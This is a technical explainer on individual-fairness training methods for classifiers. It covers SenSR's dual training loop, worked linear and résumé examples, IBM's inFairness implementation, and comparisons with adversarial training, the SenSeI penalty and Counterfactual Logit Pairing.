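
1. Draw a batch of B training examples.
2. For each example b, run the inner search with the current weights and the current λ. Call the result x̂_b.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max{0, λ − α(ε − (1/B) Σ_b d_x(x_b, x̂_b)²)}.
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ − β(1/B) Σ_b ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x̂_b, y_b).

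The learning rates α and β set the size of the updates. The gradient ∇_θ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest.

The sign in the third part comes from the derivative of the dual expression with respect to λ. The expression contains λε and subtracts λ times each squared distance, so the derivative is ε minus the average squared distance. The destinations also depend on λ, but near a maximum a small change of destination leaves the value almost unchanged, so this effect drops out. Minimising means moving λ against the derivative. If the average squared distance exceeds ε, the derivative is negative and λ rises. The larger λ penalises distance more heavily in the next batch, which keeps the search closer to the data. If the average is below ε, λ falls, and the max with zero keeps it from going negative. Yurochkin and colleagues thus let the user choose ε and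 find λ during training, whereas Sinha and colleagues fix λ in advance.

The weight update uses only the altered examples. The search starts from Emily's original résumé, which directly affects the weights only if the search leaves it unchanged.

Without the fourth part, the procedure becomes an audit of a finished model. The weights stay fixed, λ converges, and the result estimates the model's worst-case loss. For a neural network, this estimate can be too low. Duality still holds when the loss is irregular, but the inner search climbs the loss step by step and may stop at a local peak, missing worse inputs elsewhere.

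### A linear example in full

Suppose the loss is r + 0.5s plus a constant, where r is a relevant feature and s is a sensitive one. The transport cost of moving a person from (r, s) to (r′, s′) is (r − r′)² + κ(s − s′)², so κ weights changes in the sensitive feature. The radius ε is 0.01.

If the search moves r by a and s by b, it gains a + 0.5b in loss and pays λ(a² + κb²). Setting the derivatives of the difference to zero gives

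a = 1/(2λ) and b = 1/(4λκ).

Because the loss is linear, these moves are the same for every example. They cost (1 + 0.25/κ)/(4λ²) and leave a net gain of (1 + 0.25/κ)/(4λ). The dual expression therefore exceeds the ordinary average loss by

λε + (1 + 0.25/κ)/(4λ).

This is smallest at λ = ½√((1 + 0.25/κ)/ε), where the moves cost exactly ε and the worst-case increase in loss is

√(ε(1 + 0.25/κ)).

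| Price κ of changing s | Best λ | Move in r | Move in s | Increase in loss | Increase if the loss ignored s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 25.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 250 | 0.002 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.10 |

At κ = 1 the metric treats s like any other feature, and the search mostly changes r, which affects the loss more. Ignoring s would reduce the worst-case increase in loss by only about 0.01, so training does little to discourage the model from using s. At κ = 0.01 the search uses 96% of its budget on s and moves it by 0.98, which is almost a complete change of gender if s is gender coded 0 or 1. Ignoring s now reduces the worst-case increase from 0.51 to 0.10, so using s would have to improve accuracy a lot to offset the difference.

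If the slope on the sensitive feature is w instead of 0.5, the increase is √(ε(1 + w²/κ)). As κ goes to zero, this grows without limit unless w is zero, when it stays at √ε = 0.1. A smaller radius does not help, because movement along a free direction uses none of it. Blanchet and Murthy's general rule is that the worst-case loss is infinite if the loss can outgrow the transport cost, starting from examples with positive probability. The transport cost stays at zero along a free direction, so any unlimited growth in the loss is enough.

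The result depends on letting s take any value. If s could only be 0 or 1, changing it would add at most 0.5 to anyone's loss, even with no penalty for the change. Robust training could then keep a small slope on gender if that improved accuracy enough.

To see how λ changes during training, take the same example with κ = 0.01, α = 1 and a starting λ of 1, and suppose the search always finds the exact maximum. The first search uses 6.5, 650 times the budget, and λ jumps to 7.49. The second uses about 0.12, and λ rises to 7.60. It then climbs more and more slowly towards 25.5. Coming down takes longer, because the bracket in the update can never exceed ε, so λ falls by at most αε = 0.01 per step. A run that started at λ = 125 would need at least 9,950 steps to reach 25.5, and at first the search would change s by only 0.2. During that period, training would do too little to reduce the model's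 use of gender.

Yurochkin and colleagues show that the best λ is at most L/√ε, where L limits how much the loss can change per unit of fair distance. In the linear example, L is √(1 + 0.25/κ), and the best λ is exactly half this upper bound.

### Two searches instead of one

At κ = 0.01, the search has to move s fifty times as far as r. A step size that suits one is wrong for the other, and the mismatch grows as the penalty for moving in the sensitive direction falls. The code that Yurochkin and colleagues published with their paper therefore searches in two stages.

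The first stage moves each example only within the sensitive subspace. Movement there carries no penalty, so λ has no effect, and the search raises the loss as far as it can in a set number of steps. The second stage starts from the result and moves in all directions, with a penalty of λ times the squared distance. If ε is zero, the program skips the second stage. Both stages use Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable, and both start again from zero with every new batch.

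Yurochkin and colleagues report these settings for their two tasks, predicting sentiment from word embeddings and predicting income on Adult:

| Setting | Sentiment | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Radius ε | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Batches of 1,000 examples | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| First stage: steps and learning rate | 10 at 0.1 | 50 at 10 |
| Second stage: steps and learning rate | 10 at 0.01 | 40 at 0.0001 |

Each batch contains equal numbers from each class, because only a quarter of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or more. The learning rate for the weights is 0.001 in both tasks. On Adult, each weight update follows 90 search steps that each need their own gradient of the loss, whereas ordinary training computes one gradient per update.

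The researchers found that too low a learning rate in the first stage can leave the unfairness in place, while a high one does not seem to hurt. In the second stage, too high a rate can stop the model from learning its task, so they always set this rate to a tenth of ε. They report that such failures are easy to see during training and to correct, and used no automatic tuning.

The learning rates also show that the search moves examples mostly along the sensitive directions. When the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a step of Adam is roughly as long as the learning rate. Fifty steps at a rate of 10 can therefore move an example hundreds of units along a sensitive direction, although the dataset codes gender as 0 or 1. No real person has such a value, but these extreme inputs produce a large loss in any model that still responds to the direction, so training pushes the model's slope there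 towards zero, as in the linear example. Forty steps at 0.0001 change each feature by only about 0.004, which is 0.004 standard deviations for the numerical features in Adult. On this dataset, SenSR mostly trains the model to ignore the sensitive subspace and adds very little robustness to other changes.

### Available software

SenSR is part of inFairness, an IBM package for PyTorch models. It also includes SenSeI, the EXPLORE metric, a separate metric based on a sensitive subspace, and tools to audit finished models or adjust their outputs. The first release listed on piwheels' *inFairness* page is from June 2022, and the most recent is from April 2023.

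IBM's implementation differs from the published method. In *Source code for inFairness.fairalgo.sensr*, λ starts at 1 and the code calls the inner search once per batch. According to IBM's *inFairness.auditor.sensr_auditor module*, that search takes one step count and one learning rate, with no separate settings for the sensitive subspace. The paper's Adult settings use two rates, 10 and 0.0001, so anyone copying them has to choose one.

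Two parameters can also cause confusion. IBM's *inFairness.fairalgo.sensr module* describes `lr_lamb` as the λ parameter, but the code uses it as the learning rate for λ. The name `lr_param` suggests a learning rate for the weights, but the code multiplies the loss by it. Scaling the loss is equivalent to scaling the learning rate in plain gradient descent, but it hardly changes Adam's updates because Adam rescales its gradients.

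For audits, inFairness divides each example's loss after the search by its loss before. For Emily's résumé, the ratio would be 1.0/0.2 = 5 under the model that uses the name. According to IBM's *Auditors*, the program reports the average ratio and a lower confidence bound, at 95% by default, and gives a verdict if the user supplies a threshold. Ratios can exaggerate small differences when the model is very accurate. If a change of name lowers the predicted chance of the correct answer from 99.9% to 99%, the logarithmic loss rises tenfold.

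AI Fairness 360, a broader IBM toolkit, offers the same SenSR code through an interface in the style of the machine learning library scikit-learn. According to the toolkit's documentation, the reported validation loss, measured on data held back from training, includes no fairness term, and users should not use it to decide when to stop training. In the résumé example, the model that uses the name has the lower ordinary loss, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would favour the unfair model.

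## What is shared with adversarial training and what differs

SenSR takes its training algorithm from adversarial training, and both methods search for the same kind of fault. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a small distance of x but gets a different answer from the model. If the distance is the fair metric, x and x′ represent two comparable people whom the model treats differently. When a classifier is deterministic and different answers count as 1 apart, it meets the individual fairness condition with Lipschitz constant L exactly when inputs closer than 1/L in the fair metric always get the same answer.

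### Three objectives

Mądry and colleagues limit how far each example can move. With d as an ordinary distance and r as the limit, their objective on n training examples is

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i max_{x′ : d(x_i, x′) ≤ r} ℓ(θ; x′, y_i).

Sinha and colleagues replace the limit with a fixed price γ:

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i sup_{x′} [ℓ(θ; x′, y_i) − γ d(x_i, x′)²].

SenSR fixes the average budget ε, lets the price λ adjust to it, and measures distance with the fair metric:

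min_θ inf_{λ ≥ 0} { λε + (1/n) Σ_i sup_{x′} [ℓ(θ; x′, y_i) − λ d_x(x_i, x′)²] }.

Mądry and colleagues solve the inner problem by projected gradient ascent. Each step changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If the result exceeds the limit, the method replaces it with the nearest permitted image. The other two methods can move an example any distance, provided that the loss rises by more than the penalty for that distance.

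| | Mądry and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues | SenSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Resist tampered inputs | Resist tampered inputs and shifts in the data | Treat comparable people alike |
| Limit on the search | Distance moved by each example | Fixed price per unit of squared distance | Average squared distance |
| Distance | Largest change to any pixel | Usually Euclidean | Fair metric |
| Labels | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
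| Size of moves | Usually too small to see | Small, where the guarantees apply | Unlimited in sensitive directions, small in others |

All three methods keep the original label when they change an input, but they need different justifications for doing so. A handwritten 3 with invisible changes is still a 3, which anyone can check by looking. Keeping the label "invite" on an altered résumé requires a judgement that the original and altered applicants deserve the same answer. If the metric wrongly ignores a direction that reflects real qualifications, the search will produce wrongly labeled examples, and the mistake can't be detected from the data.

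Adversarial training and SenSR also differ in whether altered inputs must be realistic. A security test is informative only if an attacker could submit the altered image. SenSR can learn from the impossible "people" its search creates, because it aims only to make the model stop responding to the sensitive directions.

### Limiting each move or the average

Suppose there are two training examples. Moving the first raises its loss by 1 per unit of distance, and moving the second raises its loss by 3. The budget is 0.01 in squared distance.

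A limit on each example lets both move by √0.01 = 0.1. Their losses rise by 0.1 and 0.3, so the mean loss rises by 0.20.

An average budget lets the search move the second example further by moving the first less. With a penalty of λ on squared distance, the best move for an example with slope g is g/(2λ), so the second moves three times as far as the first. Setting λ to 11.2 uses the whole budget. The moves are then 0.045 and 0.134, and their squares, 0.002 and 0.018, average 0.01. The losses rise by 0.045 and 0.402, so the mean loss rises by 0.224.

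For small moves, the limit on each example raises the mean loss by √ε times the average slope, while the average budget raises it by √ε times the root-mean-square slope. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the second formula as a first-order approximation. The two increases are equal only when all the slopes are equal. If √ε is 0.1 and one example in a hundred has a slope of 10 while the rest have a slope of zero, the loss rises by 0.01 with a limit on each example and by 0.1 with an average budget. The average budget therefore raises the loss more for a model that is very sensitive on a few examples.

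With γ fixed at 11.2, the method of Sinha and colleagues makes the same moves as the average budget. But if training then halves both slopes, the moves halve too, and the average squared distance drops to 0.0025, a quarter of the original budget. SenSR would instead lower λ to 5.6 and keep the budget at 0.01. Bai and colleagues note more generally that a fixed γ may suit some budget but is not guaranteed to be close to right for the one the user wants.

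A Wasserstein ball can also limit the largest move instead of the average. The ball then contains every distribution that the training data can become without any probability moving further than r. The examples no longer share a budget, so the search can treat each one separately. Spreading an example's probability over several points never beats putting all of it on the worst one. The worst-case expected loss is therefore

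(1/n) Σ_i max_{x′ : d(x_i, x′) ≤ r} ℓ(θ; x′, y_i),

which is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Bai and colleagues credit this result to Staib and Jegelka's work in 2017.

There is a continuous path between the two kinds of limit. In the two-point example, suppose the search must keep the average of distance to the power p below 0.1 to the power p:

| Limit | Move of first example | Move of second example | Rise in mean loss |
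|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.224 |
| p = 4 | 0.078 | 0.113 | 0.208 |
| p = 10 | 0.092 | 0.104 | 0.203 |
| Largest move | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) describes the same path in terms of transport cost. If the cost is zero up to distance r and infinite beyond it, the distributional problem and adversarial training have the same lowest worst-case loss, and some classifier is optimal for both. The cost (d/r)^p, where d is the distance moved, approaches this zero-or-infinite cost as p grows. At p = 100, it is about 0.00003 for a move of 0.9r and about 14,000 for a move of 1.1r.

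If no example moves farther than a given limit, the average move is also within that limit. The worst-case loss under a limit on the average move is therefore at least as high as under the same limit on each example, and Sinha and colleagues use this to bound the loss on individually perturbed test examples. However, Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that their search detects only aggregate violations of individual fairness, so a moderate rise in worst-case loss could mean a slight disadvantage for many people or a severe one for a few.

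The distinction disappears along free directions because movement there uses none of the budget. When ε = 0, SenSR is the adversarial training used by Mądry and colleagues, with the whole sensitive subspace as the set of permitted changes. The shared budget affects only moves outside the subspace, which were tiny on the Adult dataset.

Experiments on images also suggest that the type of budget matters little by itself. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same network both ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range.

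| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Limit on each example | Wasserstein training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 84.8% | 83.9% |
| Under attack, best point in training | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Under attack, end of training | 45.2% | 46.6% |

Both networks became less robust on test images late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting. Adding a second source of uncertainty, in the weights of the training examples, raised the final figure to 48.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 83.3%. These experiments did not concern fairness, but they are a good reason to audit SenSR's models on held-out people, because SenSR also trains on altered copies of a finite dataset.

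### When the inner search is easy

A gradient search may stop at a local peak of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but had very similar losses, so it hardly mattered which one the search reached. Mądry and colleagues could not rule out rare higher peaks that gradient methods miss. Their searches also stayed within a small box around each image, so the finding may not apply to SenSR, which moves much farther through the sensitive subspace.

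Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by making the price high enough. Suppose an example starts at zero and its loss after a move of x is sin x. At price γ, the search maximises

sin x − γx².

The second derivative is −sin x − 2γ, which is negative everywhere if γ is above 0.5, so the function then has a single peak and gradient ascent will find it. At γ = 0.1 there is a second, lower peak near x = −3.8, where a search could get stuck.

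Their general result has two main conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the transport cost must be strongly convex, curving upwards by at least 1 in every direction. (This L is different from the Lipschitz constant in the fairness condition.) If γ is greater than L, the transport penalty outweighs any upward curve in the loss, so each inner search has one maximum. For a neural network, training then approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at the same rate as ordinary training.

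A large penalty γ permits only small perturbations. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues chose a γ at which the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ, the condition failed for more than 10%. They say that at large budgets their method becomes a heuristic, like the methods they compared it with. In their tests it matched or beat those methods against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

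Many networks do not meet the smoothness condition. The common ReLU unit outputs max(0, z) for an input z, and its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite L exists. Building on work by Katz and co-authors, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst input within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. An efficient method that worked for all of these networks could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The result concerns the hardest cases, so the search may still be easy for a particular trained network. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units such as ELUs.

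Another option is to average the loss over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, as in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020). If the loss lies between 0 and M, the averaged loss is smooth with L = 2M/σ², even for a ReLU network. Squared Euclidean distance has a second derivative of 2, so any penalty weight above M/σ² gives the search a single peak. At such a weight, however, the search never moves an example further than σ, because the loss can't rise by more than M. Covering larger moves requires more noise.

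Sinha and colleagues report that their method, even with an easy search, takes 5–10 times as long as ordinary training, similar to other forms of adversarial training. They used 15 search steps per example on the digits, fewer than SenSR used on either of its tasks. All these searches follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which decision trees do not provide.

### Free directions break the guarantee

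SenSR's transport cost fails the second condition because it is zero along the sensitive subspace and so has no curvature there. In those directions, the search objective varies only with the loss, and no value of λ can remove the loss's extra peaks.

The guarantee fails, for example, for a linear classifier with logistic loss. Its loss curves upwards in every direction that affects its output, so it has no peak along a free direction, and the search continues until it reaches the program's step limit. This does little harm, because the gradient always points the same way and every step raises the loss. In a neural network, the loss may rise and fall several times along the same direction, so the search may miss the worst case.

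Sinha and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used the squared largest pixel change as the cost. That cost does not curve in all directions either, so they gave up the guarantee and used a heuristic search.

Giving sensitive changes a small weight in the squared distance would restore the curvature. If that weight is κ = 0.01 times the normal one, the inner search has a single peak when 2λκ > L, or λ > 50L. But λ also scales the penalty on every other change, so a value that high leaves almost no robustness to changes in ordinary features. SenSR also adjusts λ to meet the budget, and nothing in the algorithm keeps it above this threshold. Noise doesn't solve the problem, because it limits the curvature of the loss but adds none to the transport cost.

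In newer statistical work, Kim and Kwon study the worst-case loss computed from n randomly drawn examples instead of the whole population. Under certain conditions, its variation around its average is approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. One condition is that the cost is strictly convex and grows faster than distance, which again excludes directions in which moving an example has zero cost.

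They require this because a hard limit on how far each example can move can make the worst-case error jump when the data change slightly. In one of their examples, three equally common classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the horizontal change plus the vertical change, and each point can move by at most 1. All three can reach (0, 0), where no classifier can tell them apart, so the worst-case error is at least two-thirds. If the third point starts slightly further to the left, it can no longer reach any location that the others can reach, and the best achievable worst-case error drops to one-third.

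A possible workaround for SenSR is to first project out the free directions, along which the search can move people freely, since the squared distance is strictly convex in the remaining directions. This should lose nothing in Kim and Kwon's theory, where the classifier can be any function of the input, because an optimal classifier can ignore the free directions.

### The same method with a different metric

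If SenSR's fairness comes from its fair metric, replacing that metric with Euclidean distance should remove much of the benefit. Yurochkin and colleagues compared the two metrics in their sentiment experiment, in which a classifier learns to tell positive words such as "smart" from negative ones such as "anxiety". The classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and its input is a word's 300-dimensional GloVe embedding. They ran each method ten times, training on 90% of the words and testing on the rest.

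The first two fairness tests use 94 first names, 49 typical of White Americans and 45 of African-Americans. Of these names, 48 are female and 46 male. A name's score is the log-odds that the network assigns to "positive", and the race and gender gaps are the differences between the groups' average scores. A third test compares the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" to see whether any improvement extends beyond names.

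Yurochkin and colleagues learned the fair metric from a list of popular New York baby names, much as in the FACE experiment, and gave no weight to differences along 50 directions. Only 32 of the 94 test names appear on that list. An "expert" version instead gave no weight to differences along the directions given by the 94 test names.

| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
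| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Debiased embeddings (Bolukbasi and co-authors) | 94% | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Robust training, Euclidean distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Projecting out the 50 directions | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, 50 directions | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, expert list | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

The ordinary network tended to rate White names as positive and gave the median African-American name a negative score. Because the scores are log-odds, a gap of 7.01 means the typical odds of "positive" were about 1,100 times as high for White names. Robust training with Euclidean distance reduced this ratio to about 48, and SenSR reduced it to 1.35, with the same accuracy.

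General robustness therefore helps, probably because it makes the network less sensitive in every direction, including those that separate names. But most of the remaining gap disappeared only with the fair metric. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because a radius means something different under each metric and SenSR also searches separately within the sensitive subspace. These differences are unlikely to explain a race gap thirteen times as large.

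Projection and SenSR used the same 50 directions, yet projection left a race gap of 1.00, probably because 50 directions don't capture every difference between names. Projection removes those directions, but the network can still use whatever remains. SenSR's radius was above zero, so it also trained the network to resist small changes outside the subspace they span.

The expert version had the smallest gaps between names, partly because the researchers tested it on the names that defined its metric. On the cuisine sentences, its gap was 1.11, nearly five times SenSR's 0.23. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness overfitting and warn that a very specific list may not help with anything outside it. A single pair of sentences is weak evidence about how far either version generalises, but it did reveal a problem that didn't show up in the name tests.

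### Adversarial debiasing is a different method

The word "adversarial" has another meaning in some fairness methods. In adversarial debiasing, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed in 2018, the adversary is a second model that tries to predict a person's protected attribute from the classifier's output. The classifier learns to do its own task while making that prediction difficult. The method does not change anyone's input or use a fair metric. Training requires the protected attribute, whereas SenSR needs it at most to learn the metric.

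The goal is also different. Adversarial debiasing aims for group fairness, in this case equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups.

On the Adult dataset, Yurochkin and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing improved group fairness but reduced individual fairness. Compared with an ordinary network, it reduced the gender gap in true positive rates (the root mean square over the two income classes) from 0.179 to 0.082. But the share of people who kept the same prediction under every combination of gender and race fell from 86.5% to 84.1%, and the share who kept it when only their listing as a husband or a wife was changed fell from 84.8% to 80.7%.

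## How fairness penalties work and why they are easier to tune

A fairness penalty keeps the ordinary training loss, which SenSR replaces with a worst-case loss, and adds a term that penalizes giving different outputs to comparable people. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, explains that enforcing the fairness condition on every pair of people is usually intractable, so most methods add a looser version of it to the training objective. Of these methods, the most similar to SenSR is SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance), which Yurochkin and Sun introduced a year later.

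### The penalty

SenSeI looks for the model h that minimises

L(h) + ρR(h).

L(h) is the ordinary average loss, R(h) measures unfairness, and the weight ρ sets the price of unfairness. To define R(h), pair each person x with an altered version x′. R(h) is the largest average change in output that any such pairing Π can produce within a transport budget:

R(h) = max_Π E_Π[d_y(h(x), h(x′))], subject to E_Π[d_x(x, x′)²] ≤ ε.

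The people x must follow the data distribution, while their altered versions x′ can be anywhere. Yurochkin and Sun allow any distance in the budget, but their experiments use the squared fair metric, as SenSR does.

The three-résumé example shows how the penalty works. If its losses are logarithmic, a loss of 0.2 on a résumé labeled "invite" means that the model gives an interview chance of e^(−0.2), or 82%. With d_y as the difference in probability and ε = 0.01, the two models compare as follows:

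| | Emily | Lakisha | Greg | Ordinary loss L | Penalty R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the name | 82% | 37% | 61% | 0.29 | 0.316 |
| Model that ignores the name | 67% | 67% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.001 |

Nearly all of the 0.316 comes from moving the 0.7 probability on Emily's résumé to Lakisha's, which changes the output by 0.45. SenSeI selects the model that uses the name if the penalty weight ρ is below about 0.44, and the model that ignores it if ρ is higher. SenSR has no penalty weight, and at the same radius it always selects the model that ignores the name.

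The penalty has a dual with the same structure as SenSR's:

R(h) = inf_{λ ≥ 0} { λε + (1/n) Σ_i sup_{x′} [d_y(h(x_i), h(x′)) − λ d_x(x_i, x′)²] }.

### One change to the inner search

SenSeI trains in the same loop as SenSR, with the same rule for adjusting λ. Two steps are different:

1. For each example b in a batch of B, find the altered input x̂_b that maximises d_y(h(x_b), h(x̂_b)) − λ d_x(x_b, x̂_b)².
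2. Update the weights, with learning rate η: θ ← θ − η(1/B) Σ_b ∇_θ[ℓ(θ; x_b, y_b) + ρ d_y(h(x_b), h(x̂_b))].

SenSeI's search differs from SenSR's in one term. SenSR maximises the loss ℓ(θ; x̂_b, y_b), which compares the output for the altered person with the original person's label. SenSeI instead compares that output with the output for the original person. In SenSeI's weight update, the model therefore learns the task from the original examples, and the altered ones enter only through the penalty.

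This affects which kinds of unfairness the search can find. Suppose Lakisha's résumé were in the training data, labeled "invite". For the model that uses the name, changing it to Emily would lower the loss from 1.0 to 0.2, so SenSR's search would not make that change. SenSeI's search would, because the interview chance rises from 37% to 82%.

With more than two classes, SenSR can miss a difference between a model's outputs. For example, a model that predicts occupations might give a surgeon's biography a 60% chance of "surgeon" whichever pronouns it contains, but assign the other 40% to "dentist" with male pronouns and to "nurse" with female pronouns. The logarithmic loss depends only on the 60%, so it is the same for both versions even though the outputs differ. Yurochkin and Sun therefore describe their requirement as the stronger of the two.

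The penalty also doesn't require labels, so an employer could compute it on applicants whose outcomes are unknown and use labeled applicants only for the ordinary loss.

### Fairness on average

Yurochkin and Sun call a model distributionally individually fair (DIF) at tolerances ε and δ if R(h) ≤ δ. This condition limits an average, whereas Dwork and colleagues set a limit for every pair of people, and Markov's inequality relates the two limits.

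For each person x, let T(x) be the input within distance √ε whose output differs most from x's, and call that difference D. Nobody moves farther than √ε, so the average squared distance is at most ε and the whole set of moves fits the budget. R(h) is the maximum over all moves that fit, so the average of D is at most δ. If a share q of people had a difference of τ or more, they alone would add at least qτ to the average. Therefore qτ ≤ δ, or

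P(D ≥ τ) ≤ δ/τ.

With δ = 0.02, at most 20% of people can have a comparable input whose output differs by 0.1 or more. Lowering that limit to 1% would require δ = 0.001. DIF therefore allows serious unfairness to a few people, as SenSR's definition does. It is also stricter in one way than a limit for each person, because everyone shares one budget.

A model that gives everyone the same output has R(h) = 0, so it satisfies DIF at any tolerance. It would still fail DRF, SenSR's definition, if its loss were too high. SenSeI relies on the ordinary loss to keep the model useful, but a very large ρ can make the penalty outweigh that loss. When ε is positive, the search can also change relevant features such as experience, so the penalty discourages the model from using those too. At ε = 0, the penalty applies only to differences along the sensitive subspace.

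Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) use the name DIF in a second sense in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*. They find the largest change in output within a fixed distance of each person, then average it over the worst population in a Wasserstein ball. Their training objective adds a bound on this average to the ordinary loss, with a weight α. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, also fix the distance for each person but don't use a Wasserstein ball. They minimise λ times the loss plus 1 − λ times the worst change in output, so λ = 1 is ordinary training and λ = 0 ignores accuracy. Dividing by λ gives the ordinary loss plus a penalty with weight ρ = (1 − λ)/λ.

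### Penalties on hand-made substitutions

Counterfactual Logit Pairing (CLP) does without a fair metric and an inner search. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, developed it after finding that a classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. CLP takes a comment that contains a word from a list of identity terms, replaces the word with a random other one from the list, and adds

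ρ |g(x) − g(x′)|

to the loss. Here g is the logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability.

Garg and colleagues trained on Wikipedia comments with 35 identity words and kept others for testing. They measured the average change in predicted toxicity when they swapped identity words in short, non-toxic comments from another forum:

| Weight ρ | Change for training words | Change for held-out words |
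|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The weight gives fine control over the listed words but has little effect on others. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964. At ρ = 5, the classifier rated both example sentences 14% likely to be toxic.

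Some substitutions should change the model's prediction, because "That's so gay" is often an insult and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that equal predictions for them can harm the more vulnerable group. They compared the model at ρ = 5 with the ordinary one on toxic comments that contained identity terms. The penalty caused 83 new mistakes, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them involved an asymmetric pair. It also corrected 20 of the ordinary model's mistakes, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

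Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments did not solve the problem. The network had learned nearly identical internal representations for all the identity words, so it treated them alike in toxic comments too. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) keeps the penalty but analyses the language of stereotypes to judge whether one group's name can replace another's in a given sentence.

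SenSeI has the same difficulty, since its metric for toxic comments comes from similar substitutions. But it searches for the worst change instead of using a random one, and it can alter every comment, including those without a listed word. It also works on tables of personal data. Yurochkin and Sun did not run CLP on the Adult census data because they saw no clear way to define the substitutions.

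### When comparable people have different labels

Yurochkin and Sun argue that the main advantage of a penalty is control over the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They illustrate it with two-dimensional artificial data. Points at the same height are fully comparable, so the fair distance between them is zero. The labels are biased because the share of positives changes along each horizontal line. An ordinary network learns a sloping boundary that fits this bias. As ρ grows, SenSeI's boundary gradually turns horizontal, until its predictions no longer depend on horizontal position. SenSR's boundary is horizontal at every radius they tried, including ε = 0.

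To see why in a smaller example, suppose half of all applicants are at position A and half at position B, which differ only in a sensitive direction. Past recruiters invited 80% of those at A and 40% at B. The model gives interview chances p_A and p_B, and its loss is the squared difference between the chance and the label (1 for "invite", 0 for "reject"). People can move only between A and B.

With a penalty of ρ(p_A − p_B)², the best chances are 0.6 ± 0.2/(1 + 4ρ). The gap between them, 0.4/(1 + 4ρ), shrinks smoothly as ρ grows.

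SenSR at ε = 0 moves every "invite" example to the position with the lower chance and every "reject" example to the one with the higher chance. Overall, 60% of the labels are "invite", so the worst-case loss is

0.6(1 − p_low)² + 0.4 p_high².

Raising p_low always reduces this loss, and so does lowering p_high, so any gap is worth closing. The minimum has both chances at 60%.

| Method | Setting | Chance at A | Chance at B | Ordinary loss |
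|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | 80% | 40% | 0.200 |
| Penalty | ρ = 0.25 | 70% | 50% | 0.210 |
| Penalty | ρ = 1 | 64% | 56% | 0.226 |
| Penalty | ρ = 5 | 61% | 59% | 0.236 |
| SenSR | any ε | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |

This does not depend on the numbers chosen. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) studied image classifiers that should ignore small rotations and shifts. They assumed that the transformations divide all images into separate sets, each containing the versions of one image. They proved that if the model is flexible enough, every minimiser of the worst-case loss gives the same output for all images in the same set. In SenSR at ε = 0, the lines of fully comparable people correspond to these sets.

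Yang and colleagues also showed that if the labels have the same distribution throughout each set, the model with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. A 6 rotated by a few degrees is still a 6, so robustness to small rotations need not reduce accuracy. Biased labels break this condition, and in the example the ordinary loss rises from 0.200 to 0.240. If the people at A and B are equally qualified, that rise measures only how far the model has departed from the recruiters' bias.

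Neither a penalty nor SenSR can identify which of the recruiters' decisions were mistakes. The result of each also depends on how many people are at each position. If 90% of applicants were at A, both SenSR and a very large penalty would give everyone a rate of 76%, close to the rate the recruiters applied to the majority.

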